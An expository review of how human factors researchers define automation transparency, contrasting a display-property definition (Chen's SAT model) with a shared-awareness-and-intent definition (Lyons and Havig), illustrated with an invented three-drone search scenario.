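# Two definitions of transparency in automation: a property of the system, or shared awareness and intent

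## What automation transparency means and the terms needed to discuss it

Automation transparency is a concept in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. It concerns how well the people who supervise or rely on a machine can understand what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers have applied the concept to aircraft, nuclear control rooms, cars, military drones and robots, and they broadly agree that people in these settings need such understanding, but they define transparency differently. Some use the word for a quality of the system, usually of its display. Others use it for something a person and a machine achieve together, when each has a correct picture of the situation and of what the other is trying to do. A specification that asks for "transparent automation" can therefore mean two quite different things.

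Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person would otherwise perform. An agent is automation that chooses its own actions toward a goal, such as software that plans a route. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir note in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). The difference matters here because people will want to know why an agent chose one action over another. The operator is the person who supervises, works with or relies on the automation.

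### Why operators need to understand automation

Much of the research concerns supervisory control, in which automation does the moment-to-moment work while an operator sets goals, watches the results and steps in when something goes wrong. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed models of how people perform this role with semiautonomous undersea vehicles. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, listed similar jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients. In such jobs, a single decision can have very serious consequences, and the operator has to absorb a lot of information quickly to make it.

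Under supervisory control, operators no longer run the process by hand, which is how they used to learn what it was doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the consequences for industrial plants, where the designer automates whatever a computer can handle and leaves the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both tasks depend on abilities that automation erodes. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target, then struggle to tell whether the plant or their own corrections are at fault. Operators also know less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has not had this time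 and acts on minimal information.

A person who no longer takes part in controlling a system loses track of it and is then slow or unable to resume control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Asking operators to watch more carefully helps little. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

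As a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, it needs human intervention less often, but its operators also become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over manually. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, calls this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), an announcement of her paper by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists contributing causes, including complacency when nothing goes wrong, excessive trust and boredom. These all get worse as the automation improves. Because the conundrum is a generalisation from four decades of research, it describes the direction of the effect but not its rate. Endsley applies it only to systems that still need human oversight to succeed.

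Transparency is attractive because it might relieve the conundrum without giving up any automation, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe as a potential "free lunch". Bainbridge's analysis gives reasons for caution. A display can show the current state, but it cannot restore a manual skill that has lapsed. It is also useful only to someone who can interpret it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), restating Bainbridge's argument, notes that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for. And when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. To allow closer checking, the designer would have to make the computer use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

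### An example: three search drones

The remaining terms are easier to distinguish with an invented example. One operator supervises three search drones, each assigned its own sector. A planner, the software agent that assigns the routes, diverts drone 2 from its sector because the drone's battery is low. The operator did not order the change.

### Situation awareness, trust calibration and reliance

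Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on, in the sense that matters for the task. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Endsley, who divided it into three levels:

- Level 1, perception: noticing the relevant elements of the surroundings.
- Level 2, comprehension: understanding what they mean.
- Level 3, projection: anticipating what will happen to them next.

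The operator has level 1 awareness of drone 2 on noticing that it has left its sector and that its battery is low. Level 2 requires realising that the planner moved the drone because of the battery. At level 3, the operator foresees that part of the sector may go unsearched unless another drone covers it. An operator can have the lower levels without the higher ones, for example by following every movement on a map without knowing the reason for it. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), a review of work on robots that combine autonomous behaviour with human control, attributes a great many situation awareness problems to level 1 errors of perception that arise because an interface did not present information clearly.

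Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts automation and how reliable the automation is, so even quite low trust is well calibrated if the automation is unreliable. An operator who suspects every reroute when the planner's battery estimates are usually right trusts it too little. Too little trust leads people to use a capable system poorly or refuse to delegate to it. Too much trust leads to complacency, in which operators miss failures because they aren't really watching for them, as when an operator never checks battery estimates that are often wrong.

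Designers often hope that transparency will calibrate trust, since operators who can see how automation reaches its results have better grounds for judging it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, warn against treating trust and transparency as one subject. Trust has many bases unrelated to the disclosure of information, and transparency is expected to have effects other than trust. A rise in operators' trust after a redesign is therefore weak evidence that the system has become more transparent.

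Reliance is how the operator acts on the automation's output, whether by accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring it. Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one is an imperfect guide to the other. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where night-shift operators would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. She links this to the importance of skill to the individual, so the operators may not have distrusted the equipment. In the drone example, an operator might accept a reroute despite doubting it, because there is no time to examine it.

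Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. Research on transparency therefore usually considers mental workload, the demand a task places on a person's limited mental resources. More information about the automation gives the operator more to read, but it may also save the effort of working out what the automation is doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues name display design as one factor that may decide which effect prevails. Withholding the information is also risky. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes a sudden rise in workload when an unexpected event occurs and the operator cannot make sense of the automation's behaviour.

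### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, both found in ordinary English. Seeing-into transparency makes the automation's workings visible to the operator, as a glass back shows the gears of a watch. Seeing-through transparency makes the automation unnoticeable, like a clean window, so that the operator seems to act on the task directly.

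Teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance, is the standard example of seeing-through transparency. The operator moves a control device, a remote robot arm reproduces the movement, and signals from the arm travel back to the operator. Alonso and de la Puente explain that in a system that is transparent in this sense, the arm tracks the control device exactly and the operator perceives the remote environment realistically, without feeling the equipment in between. Communication delays reduce this transparency. Similarly, an exoskeleton, a robot that a person wears, is transparent if it follows the wearer's movements without any resistance that the wearer can feel. Neither the operator nor the wearer needs to understand how the machine works. A panel explaining the arm's control software might even make the system less transparent by drawing the operator's attention to the equipment.

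Skraaning and colleagues think these opposed meanings cause confusion and propose calling the seeing-into sense "apparency", a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank. The proposal has some merit, since a robotics engineer and an aviation psychologist could both agree to a requirement for "transparent" controls and expect opposite things. But the older word has been hard to replace. Skraaning and colleagues use "seeing-into transparency" through most of their own report, and van de Merwe and colleagues still write "transparent", though they agree that "apparent" would be the better adjective.

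Neither kind is preferable in every case. Electronic stability control in cars silently compensates for loss of traction during braking and steering, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers its workings. They also expect a radical seeing-into approach to overload operators with information. The flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX is a case for showing a system's workings, because it acted without the pilots' knowledge. A single product may need both kinds at different times. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart give the example of a navigation app. A driver should be able to follow the route without attending to the app itself, but when planning the trip may want to know why the algorithm selects one road over another. Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can offer high degrees of both kinds at once, but the app can switch between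 them.

Human factors researchers generally mean seeing-into transparency when they use the word without qualification, and the rest of the discussion follows them.

### From eight descriptions to two definitions

Even with the seeing-through sense set aside, definitions of transparency still differ. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, a study of displays for supervising large groups of robots, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) found transparency defined as a communication, a process, a method, a mechanism, a property, an emergent characteristic, an explanation and a quality of an interface, and added their own definition of it as a principle. Alonso and de la Puente call transparency a kind of "suitcase word", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word with several meanings packed inside. The definitions they discuss include the opposite of unpredictability,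 a robot's offering explanations of its actions, and the extent to which users understand a robot's ability, intent and constraints.

Sorting these definitions by what evidence would show that transparency is present is more useful than sorting them by their nouns, because "method" and "mechanism" can each describe a feature of a display or a way of reaching mutual understanding. An assessor could in principle check for transparency under some definitions by inspecting the system and its interface, but under others would have to find out what accurate information the operator and the machine each have about the situation and about each other. This test reduces the list to two definitions but loses some finer distinctions.

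Under the property definition, transparency is a quality that a system or its interface has to some degree, whether or not a particular operator understands anything. The version most common in robotics comes from Chen and colleagues, who in 2014 described transparency as an interface quality that enables an operator to understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts what an agent should display into three levels that match Endsley's. Someone applying the property definition to drone 2 would check whether the display shows the new route, the low battery as the reason for it, and what the drone will do next.

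Under the shared-awareness definition, transparency is established through interaction between the operator and the machine. Lyons and Havig, also in 2014, called it a "method to establish shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine". Shared awareness means that both have matching, correct information about the task, the surroundings and each other. Shared intent means that they pursue compatible goals and each can tell what the other is trying to do. For drone 2, this requires that the operator actually understand why the drone left and that the planner have correct information about the operator's aims, such as which sector the operator most wants searched.

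The requirement applies to both human and machine, so Lyons's model covers the information each has about the other. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) similarly warn that without mutual understanding, driver and vehicle will misread each other's intentions and actions.

Some definitions fall between the two. One of the definitions above treats transparency as the extent to which users understand a robot. Assessing transparency in this sense requires examining the users as well as the interface, which the property definition does not require. But the robot does not need any information about the users, as it would under the shared-awareness definition. Andrada and colleagues similarly treat transparency as a relation between a technology and a particular person or group, so one system can be transparent to its designer and opaque to its user.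 Even the property definition has to specify the intended operators somehow, since no display is understandable to everyone.

The two definitions are also easy to confuse because an interface is the usual means of satisfying either. Alonso and de la Puente quote Lyons and Havig's wording but then discuss transparency as a property of the interface, because they take interface design to be the main method of establishing shared awareness and intent. This substitution is harmless as long as a good display reliably produces shared awareness, but an operator who is busy with drone 3 may miss the full reason for drone 2's departure even when it is on the screen.

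## Transparency defined as a property of the system

Under the property definition, a display that shows the reason for drone 2's departure is transparent even if a busy operator never reads it. Transparency depends on what the display would let an operator understand, so a designer can build it in, and an assessor can look for it, before the system goes into service. However, what the display would let an operator understand depends partly on who the operator is.

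### Endsley's and Chen's wordings

In 2003, Endsley and her co-authors defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defined agent transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", namely how well the interface enables an operator to understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research on people working with AI systems, combined the two definitions, using Chen's list to specify what an operator should be able to understand and predict.

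A very simple system can be more transparent under Endsley's definition than under Chen's. If the planner followed one fixed rule, such as recalling any drone whose battery falls to 20%, an operator who knew the rule could predict every recall without any display of reasons. The planner would be transparent in Endsley's sense, but it would have little transparency in Chen's sense until an interface conveyed the rule. Under Endsley's definition, a designer could also increase transparency by simplifying the planner without changing the screen. In practice the two definitions differ little because, as Alonso and de la Puente point out, Endsley's later model of how people oversee automation also places transparency in the interface.

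Researchers also disagree about how much the operator should be able to see. Chen lists four items, while Skraaning and colleagues list seven: the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. They lengthened their earlier list because they kept finding new expectations in the literature.

### Where the SAT model comes from

Chen and colleagues developed the SAT model at the US Army Research Laboratory while working on displays for military robots and planning software. They drew mainly on three earlier theories.

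Chen and colleagues based the model on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which they turned into three groups of information that an interface should supply about an agent.

They took the scheme of purpose, process and performance from John Lee, who studies trust in automation. Purpose concerns whether people are using the automation as its designer intended. Process concerns whether its method suits the task, and performance concerns how reliable, predictable and capable it is. For the drone planner, whether its range estimates allow for wind would be a question about process, and how often those estimates have been right would be a question about performance. Lee proposed showing operators all of this, along with its history, in a simplified form that does not overload them.

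The third theory, the belief-desire-intention account, describes how rational agents behave. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department's research group, Bhaskara (2017) describes beliefs as the agent's information about the world, desires as the goals it could pursue, and intentions as the goals it has committed itself to. The planner's beliefs include drone 2's battery level. Its desires are to search every sector and to lose no drones. When it can no longer do both with drone 2, it forms the intention to bring the drone home. The account lists the parts of an agent's reasoning that an interface could display.

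Chen and colleagues also list Lyons and Havig's paper, then in press, among the work they used. The leading property definition therefore draws partly on the source of the shared-awareness definition.

### What each level displays

The table fills in the three levels for the drone example, with invented figures.

| Level | What the interface displays | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: basic information | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Drone 2 has 22% charge. It has left its sector and is flying back to base along the route on the map. |
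| 2: rationale | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account | Finishing the search would leave too little charge to fly home against the wind. A shorter search would not save enough. |
| 3: outcomes | Predicted results, the likelihood of success or failure, and uncertainty about the predictions | Drone 2 should land in six minutes with 5–9% charge. A third of its sector will remain unsearched. |

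Chen and colleagues give examples of how to display this information. At level 1, a proposed route can appear as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it. At level 2, larger icons can mark the vehicles that would arrive soonest, and fainter icons can mark those that lack the right equipment, so the operator sees at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle. At level 3, the margins around a predicted path can widen where the prediction is less certain.

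The level 2 information allows an operator to correct the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that makes a plan to satisfy three constraints. The operator knows from intelligence reports, which the agent cannot read, that one of the constraints is unimportant. If the interface shows the constraints, the operator can tell the agent to ignore that one. Otherwise the operator may never realise that a better plan exists. In the same way, someone who knows that the wind has just dropped could overrule the recall of drone 2.

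Unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, the levels of the SAT model need not build on one another, and Chen and colleagues do not think every situation calls for all three. When time is short, an operator may only need to know what the agent proposes (level 1) and what will probably follow (level 3). For drone 2, the operator would see that it is on its way home and that a third of the sector will go unsearched. A display with only these two levels may therefore be transparent enough for the task.

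Chen and colleagues also did not expect transparency to increase trust. If the display shows that the planner's battery estimates are poor, the operator should trust the planner less.

### Where uncertainty fits

The 2014 model places uncertainty in level 3, alongside the predictions, but an agent can also be unsure about the present. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that travels with an infantry squad. If the robot has no information about where it could shelter from enemy fire, it should notify the operator. They treat this notification as part of level 2.

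The National Academies committee drew on a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty can arise at every level of awareness and again in the final decision. All four kinds could affect drone 2:

- The battery sensor may be faulty (uncertainty about data).
- The planner may be wrong to class 22% as too low for the rest of the search (uncertainty about comprehension).
- The drone may land with more or less charge than predicted (uncertainty about projection).
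- Recalling the drone may not turn out to be the best choice, even if the planner has everything else right (uncertainty about the decision).

This arrangement is more useful to a designer than a single entry at level 3, because an operator should take a second reading when a sensor is suspect but keep a larger reserve when a forecast is doubtful. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues kept uncertainty at level 3 when they restated the model in 2018. Yet in two of the experiments they describe, the researchers put uncertainty in a separate condition from the other level 3 information.

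### Whether transparency can be judged without naming an operator

"Understandable" and "predictable", like "soluble", describe what philosophers call dispositions. A thing has a disposition because of what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A dry sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Transparency is also a disposition under Chen and colleagues' definition, because an interface is transparent if a suitable operator who used it would come to understand the agent.

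By this definition, the display can be transparent even though the busy operator misses the message about drone 2, just as sugar is soluble even when a sealed plastic bag keeps it from dissolving in water. But saying that something has a disposition means little unless the conditions are clear. People who call sugar soluble are normally understood to mean in water at ordinary temperatures. Transparency has no such convention, so anyone who calls a system transparent must say which operators, which task and how much training they have in mind.

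Training matters because people use what they already know to read a display. In the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, people accustomed to interpreting designs and symbols did so far more efficiently than people who were not. Chen and colleagues also discuss an icon that shows five kinds of evidence about an agent's trustworthiness in a small set of coloured panels, so that the operator can take everything in at a glance. They expected it to be slow to learn and thought that users might confuse two states that differ in only one detail. An operator who had mastered the icon might well understand the agent faster from it than from a page of text, but a newcomer would do better with the text, so which display is more transparent depends on the operator.

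The task also matters. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that people doing a very familiar task can infer an agent's intent from minimal cues, but in an unfamiliar one the agent has to communicate its reasoning or predictions explicitly. A screen that omits the reason for a recall could therefore be adequate for an experienced drone crew but not for a new one.

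Defining transparency purely by content, as a list of items that the interface displays, would be coherent and would avoid these complications, but it would leave out comprehension, which is the point of Chen's definition. An assessor could check the list from a screenshot, without considering the operator. Experimenters come close to this definition when they label a display "level 1+2" according to what is on it. Under it, a complete log of the planner's calculations would count as fully transparent, although hardly any operator could use it. Even a short and accurate display can mislead through its format. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, whereas the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks about fivefold.

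Inspection can thus establish that the right information is present, legible and correct, but not that the intended operators would understand it. Skraaning and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review of the experiments, saying they know of no analytical method that could replace realistic testing of a transparent design.

Designers who leave the conditions open can also explain away any failure to understand the display by saying that the operators were too busy, badly trained or wrong for the job. They can prevent this by specifying the conditions before the test. For example, they might claim that a licensed operator with two days' training, supervising three drones, could give the reason for a reroute within ten seconds of seeing it. Transparency is still a property of the display here, because the claim is about whether operators of a certain kind would understand it,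 and the planner doesn't need any information about them.

### The critique of the SAT model

Skraaning and colleagues call the SAT model the most ambitious formulation of seeing-into transparency, and they are also among its sharpest critics. In 2019, Skraaning, Jamieson and two co-authors wrote a critique for the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. They objected to the model's weak conceptual foundations, its ambiguous content and structure, its overreach and the unconvincing early experiments behind it. Their 2020 report for Idaho National Laboratory takes the argument further. (It credits the model to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but the work came from the Army's.)

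One reason to doubt the foundations is that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues match Endsley's levels one to one with the levels of a display, with level 1 information supporting perception, level 2 comprehension and level 3 projection. But the operator has to perceive and understand every item on the screen, whatever its level, and an item at one level can improve awareness at another. For example, a prediction that drone 2 would have crashed before reaching base helps the operator understand why the planner recalled it. In one experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report, adding predictions to the display improved participants' comprehension of the agent's reasoning.

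The ambiguity of the levels is easier to document. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface, and that interfaces from the laboratory that created the model were inconsistent with each other. The 2014 report by Chen and colleagues already has this problem. It lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. It also describes a display for a vehicle that has lost its radio link, which shows where the vehicle was heading and where it will go now. The report places this display at level 2, although it assigns an agent's current plans to level 1.

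Later papers assign the same information to different levels. Li and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 2 and its planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put both at level 1. Drone 2's planned route would be the most advanced kind of information in the first scheme and the most basic in the second. Bhaskara's review shows that this inconsistency carries over into experiments. She compared five studies, not all of which used the SAT levels, by sorting their displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency. At the high step, three studies added predicted outcomes, one added uncertainty, and one added the age of the report on which the agent based its advice. Each display also kept the information from the steps below it, so none of the five studies tested levels 1 and 3 without level 2, the pairing that Chen and colleagues recommend for urgent decisions.

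Skraaning and colleagues distinguish checking whether an interface embodies the model (verification) from testing whether such interfaces bring the predicted benefits (validation). If two "level 3" displays contain different things, a good result with one is weak evidence for the other. In 2020 they considered it premature to call the model verified or validated.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the model in 2018, before the Halden critique, but their revision bears on some of the same points. They describe the levels as "independent" in one place and "interrelated" in another. These descriptions are compatible because a designer can display any level without the others, while a change in the agent's plan also changes its reasons and predictions. The revision treats past performance as part of the agent's projections, which resolves one of the overlaps. They also concede that the original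 model may not be enough for complex military environments, and they extend it to cover two-way communication between human and agent.

The critique weakens the levels more than the definition. A designer can still use the model as a checklist of things an operator might need to know, and for that purpose it matters little whether a planned route counts as level 1 or level 3. But the levels are poor units of measurement, because two suppliers who each promise "level 2 transparency" may deliver quite different displays.

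### Transparency as something the designer sets

Despite these problems, recent studies still treat transparency as a feature that designers control, separate from the operator's awareness. Li and colleagues call transparency a "controllable design property". They add that transparency alone does not guarantee awareness, which also depends on timing, the sensory channel, the user's attention and the demands of the task.

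Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, make the separation explicit in mathematics. They studied a robot arm that helps a person pick up objects with a joystick. The software guesses which object the person wants and blends its own commands with theirs:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u is the command that moves the arm, u_h is the person's command and u_r is the robot's. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the software becomes more confident in its guess. Without feedback, the person can see the arm move but not which object the software has picked out. Belsare and colleagues therefore added a feedback signal:

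z = φ(m, r; ĝ, b)

The signal z depends on the software's best guess, ĝ, and on b, its confidence in each possible object. The designer chooses m, which is either visual or auditory, and r, which is either sparse (the best guess alone) or rich (the confidence values as well). The software that guesses the goal and blends the commands stays the same throughout. The formula has no term for what the person has understood, and the researchers measured coordination and trust separately.

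Other studies have the same structure. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), examines the effects of transparency on workload, situational awareness and trust. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, compares a fixed level of transparency with one that operators choose. That comparison makes sense only if transparency is a property of the display, because operators can't choose to understand something. Skraaning and Jamieson, who criticize the SAT model, also treat transparency as a design principle in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), although they advise caution in extending it from the automation of plant components to agents.

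Separating transparency from the operator's awareness lets researchers test whether transparency improves awareness. If the two were the same thing, that claim would be true by definition. The distinction is easy to lose. Bhaskara defines transparency as an operator's awareness of an agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention, citing Chen and colleagues. Yet her review makes sense only under the property definition, because it covers experiments in which researchers varied the transparency of a display and, in one case, measured situation awareness as an outcome.

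### Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

Displaying reasons makes a system transparent only if they are the system's actual reasons. Suppose the screen gives low battery as the reason for recalling drone 2, but the planner recalled it because a map error put a no-fly zone across its sector. The display's level 2 entry is complete, but it misleads the operator about the planner's reason. Belsare and colleagues avoid this problem because their feedback comes from the same guess that steers the arm. Even so, a truthful display may leave things out. Their rich auditory version mentions only objects in which the software has more than 40% confidence, so if three objects are about equally likely, the person hears nothing about any of them.

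This condition is harder to meet when the agent is a neural network. MYCIN, an early expert system, could explain a conclusion by tracing the rules it had applied. The National Academies committee notes that deep learning systems are difficult for people to explain and similarly difficult for machines to inspect, and compares the task to explaining how to ride a bike. Language models are deep learning systems, and they produce explanations the same way they produce any other text, so a fluent account of their reasons is not in itself evidence that those reasons led to the decision. The operator's confidence isn't evidence either. The committee cites studies in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on automation even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. A better check is to change the stated cause and run the case again. If the planner still recalls drone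 2 with a full battery, low charge was at most part of the reason.

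## Transparency defined as shared awareness and intent

Under the shared-awareness definition, a true and clearly worded reason for drone 2's recall is not enough for transparency if the operator has not understood it or the planner lacks information about the operator's aims.

Lyons and Havig (2014) proposed the definition, which calls transparency a "method", in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*. They worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and were particularly concerned with robots that depart from their original plan. One of their examples is disaster relief, where robots surveyed the damage from the 2011 tsunami in Japan and the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines. A drone looking for survivors must be free to leave its route, but people who cannot tell why it left may override it.

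Their definition builds on a model that Lyons published the previous year in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). Lyons argued that researchers had separately studied reliability figures, explanations of odd behaviour and accounts of a system's analysis, but that people who work with highly autonomous robots need all of these and more. He sorted the information into six component models. Four cover what the robot should convey about itself and its situation, which he calls robot-to-human transparency. The other two cover what it should convey about the human and the team, which he calls robot-of-human transparency.

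### What the robot conveys about itself

The intentional model covers what the robot is for and the general rules it follows when dealing with people. Lyons thinks users should learn in advance whether the robot can override an instruction, and when it would. The drone planner is meant to find missing people without losing aircraft, and it will bring a drone home if the battery is too low, even if the operator has ordered otherwise. An operator who knows this will be less surprised when drone 2 turns back.

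The task model covers the robot's current step, its goals, its progress, its capabilities and its errors. Lyons describes a search robot that hovers in one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but if the robot is supposed to be flying back to base, the same hovering suggests a fault. Under the task model, the operator would know that drone 2 is returning to base and has searched two-thirds of its sector.

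The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. Lyons imagines a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. Someone who knows this, and also knows that an enemy has compromised the sensors, can steer the robot manually. Similarly, if the planner calculates range from the manufacturer's figures for a new battery, an operator who knows that drone 2's battery is old will want the drone back even sooner.

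The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits, and how they affect what the robot can do. A robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire may detect less from higher up, and Lyons would have it report both facts. If drone 3 has to fly high over a ridge to finish drone 2's sector, the operator should know that the drone could miss someone on the ground.

These four models overlap a lot with the SAT levels. A designer could put all of this information on a screen, and an assessor using the property definition could check that it was there.

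### What the robot conveys about the human

Robot-of-human transparency also requires the system to obtain correct information about its operator. In the teamwork model, this information is the division of labour, meaning which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the human, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. When drone 2 leaves, someone has to arrange for another drone to search the remaining third of its sector. If the planner's software leaves that job to the operator, and the operator assumes the planner will do it, no drone searches that area. Lyons and Havig describe a similar gap, in which an aircraft can monitor its own fuel but cannot hand its work to another aircraft, so the human has to send a replacement.

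The human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might recommend taking on more of the work itself. If it detects dangerous fatigue, it might raise an alarm or even take control, as some systems for drivers do. While the operator is busy with drone 3, the planner could hold back routine messages and repeat the one about the unsearched ground. Lyons and Havig would also display the system's estimates of the operator's workload and stress, which would let the operator notice when the system has mistaken concentration for distress.

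Lyons writes that such systems need to understand the goals of the human user, which is central to shared intent, but none of his six models is devoted to those goals. The planner could correctly display its purpose, the division of labour and the operator's workload and still search the sectors in the wrong order, because it had no information that the missing hikers were last seen in sector 2.

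Lyons and Havig's techniques for shared intent also mostly help the human interpret the robot. They discuss its appearance, gaze, manners and displays of emotion. They suggest that a robot could describe its recommendation as being in the person's best interests "based on my assessment of your goals". That statement is useful only if the software contains such an assessment, and a designer could add the statement without one. Appearance can also mislead. Lyons and Havig cite research in which people judged robots with spider legs to be more aggressive than robots with ordinary legs or tracks, and people may form this impression whatever the robot's program does. They offer their techniques as ideas for others to discuss and test.

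### Method, process or state

Authors who connect transparency with shared understanding use the word for three things: the means of reaching that understanding, the exchange that leads to it, and the understanding itself.

Lyons and Havig treat transparency as a means to shared intent and shared awareness, which they call its "key objectives". By this wording, a transparent system could fail to achieve either. Lyons's earlier paper is less consistent. It calls transparency a mechanism for effective interaction, elsewhere equates it with accurate perceptions of the robot's ability, intent and constraints, and finally describes it as a treatment of the information an operator may need.

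Other researchers define transparency as communication between the human and the machine. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) calls transparency a "communicative act", although it also uses the word for how understandable a robot is. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues) makes both the human and the agent responsible for maintaining transparency about their own tasks and their contributions to shared ones. On this account, they have to maintain it throughout a mission.

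Transparency can also mean the resulting state of shared awareness and intent. Lyons describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which transparency meant the user's understanding of why a robot had behaved unexpectedly. *Determinants Of System Transparency And Its Influence On Trust* (Ososky, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) calls it an "emergent property of the human-robot system" that depends on the robot's design, how robot and human communicate, and what the human already believes about robots. If a newcomer replaced the drone operator, transparency could fall even if the screen stayed the same.

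Ososky and colleagues, however, only partly adopt the shared-awareness definition. They measure transparency by how apparent the system's actions and intentions are to people, which does not require the robot to have any information about those people. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, also co-authored this paper, so in the same year she published one paper that located transparency in the interface and another that located it in the human and robot together.

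| Transparency is | Drone 2's recall is transparent if | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| A method | The system can show its reasons and accept the operator's priorities | Lyons and Havig |
| A process | Planner and operator are exchanging reasons and priorities | Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues |
| A state | The operator knows why the drone left, and the planner has the operator's current priorities | Ososky and colleagues, for the operator's half |

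The method, the process and the state can each be present without the others. A system may have a good display and a form for entering priorities that nobody uses. An exchange may leave both sides with the wrong information. An experienced operator may guess correctly why drone 2 left, with no exchange at all. A supplier can deliver the method, but the process and the state also depend on the operator. The most workable version of the shared-awareness definition treats transparency as the process and judges it by whether it produces the state.

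### Two-way transparency

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the SAT model in 2018 to include what they call bidirectional transparency. They argue that the agent needs information too, because it cannot produce the best plan without knowing the human's intent, constraints and overall objective.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore want the operator to be able to adjust each part of the display, either to correct the agent's information or to add to it. The drone operator might select the reason for the recall, enter that the wind has dropped, and see the planner's new prediction. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human–Agent Communication*, give the example of an agent that sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the job becomes urgent. The human can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then assess its revised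 plan, or can propose sending an aerial drone and let the agent work out the consequences.

The two directions are not equal. In the 2018 model, the human has a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions, and Barnes and colleagues call the human the senior partner. Shared intent here means that the agent adopts the operator's goals rather than negotiating a compromise.

One of the Army's research projects already used some of this. It involved a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad, with a display that showed how the robot had classified its human teammates' activity. If the robot had classified soldiers under fire as resting, they could see the mistake, but at that stage the display had no controls for correcting it.

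Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they did not yet know how much information from the human would improve performance. Barnes and colleagues added that each trial in the earlier experiments was independent of the ones before it, "a frozen slice of time". Two-way transparency should matter most when earlier exchanges affect later decisions, so those experiments give little indication of its value.

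### Coactive design and its root in joint activity

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) derive similar requirements from interdependence, which they define as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A party is dependent when it lacks knowledge, skills, abilities or resources that the activity requires.

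Their example of a guide dog shows why information has to flow both ways. A blind person cannot see the route, so the dog navigates, but this creates a new dependency because the person now has to control where the dog goes. Similarly, the drone operator cannot calculate ranges for three drones while watching three video feeds, so the planner takes over the routes. The operator then has to tell the planner their priorities, which was unnecessary when they flew the drones by hand.

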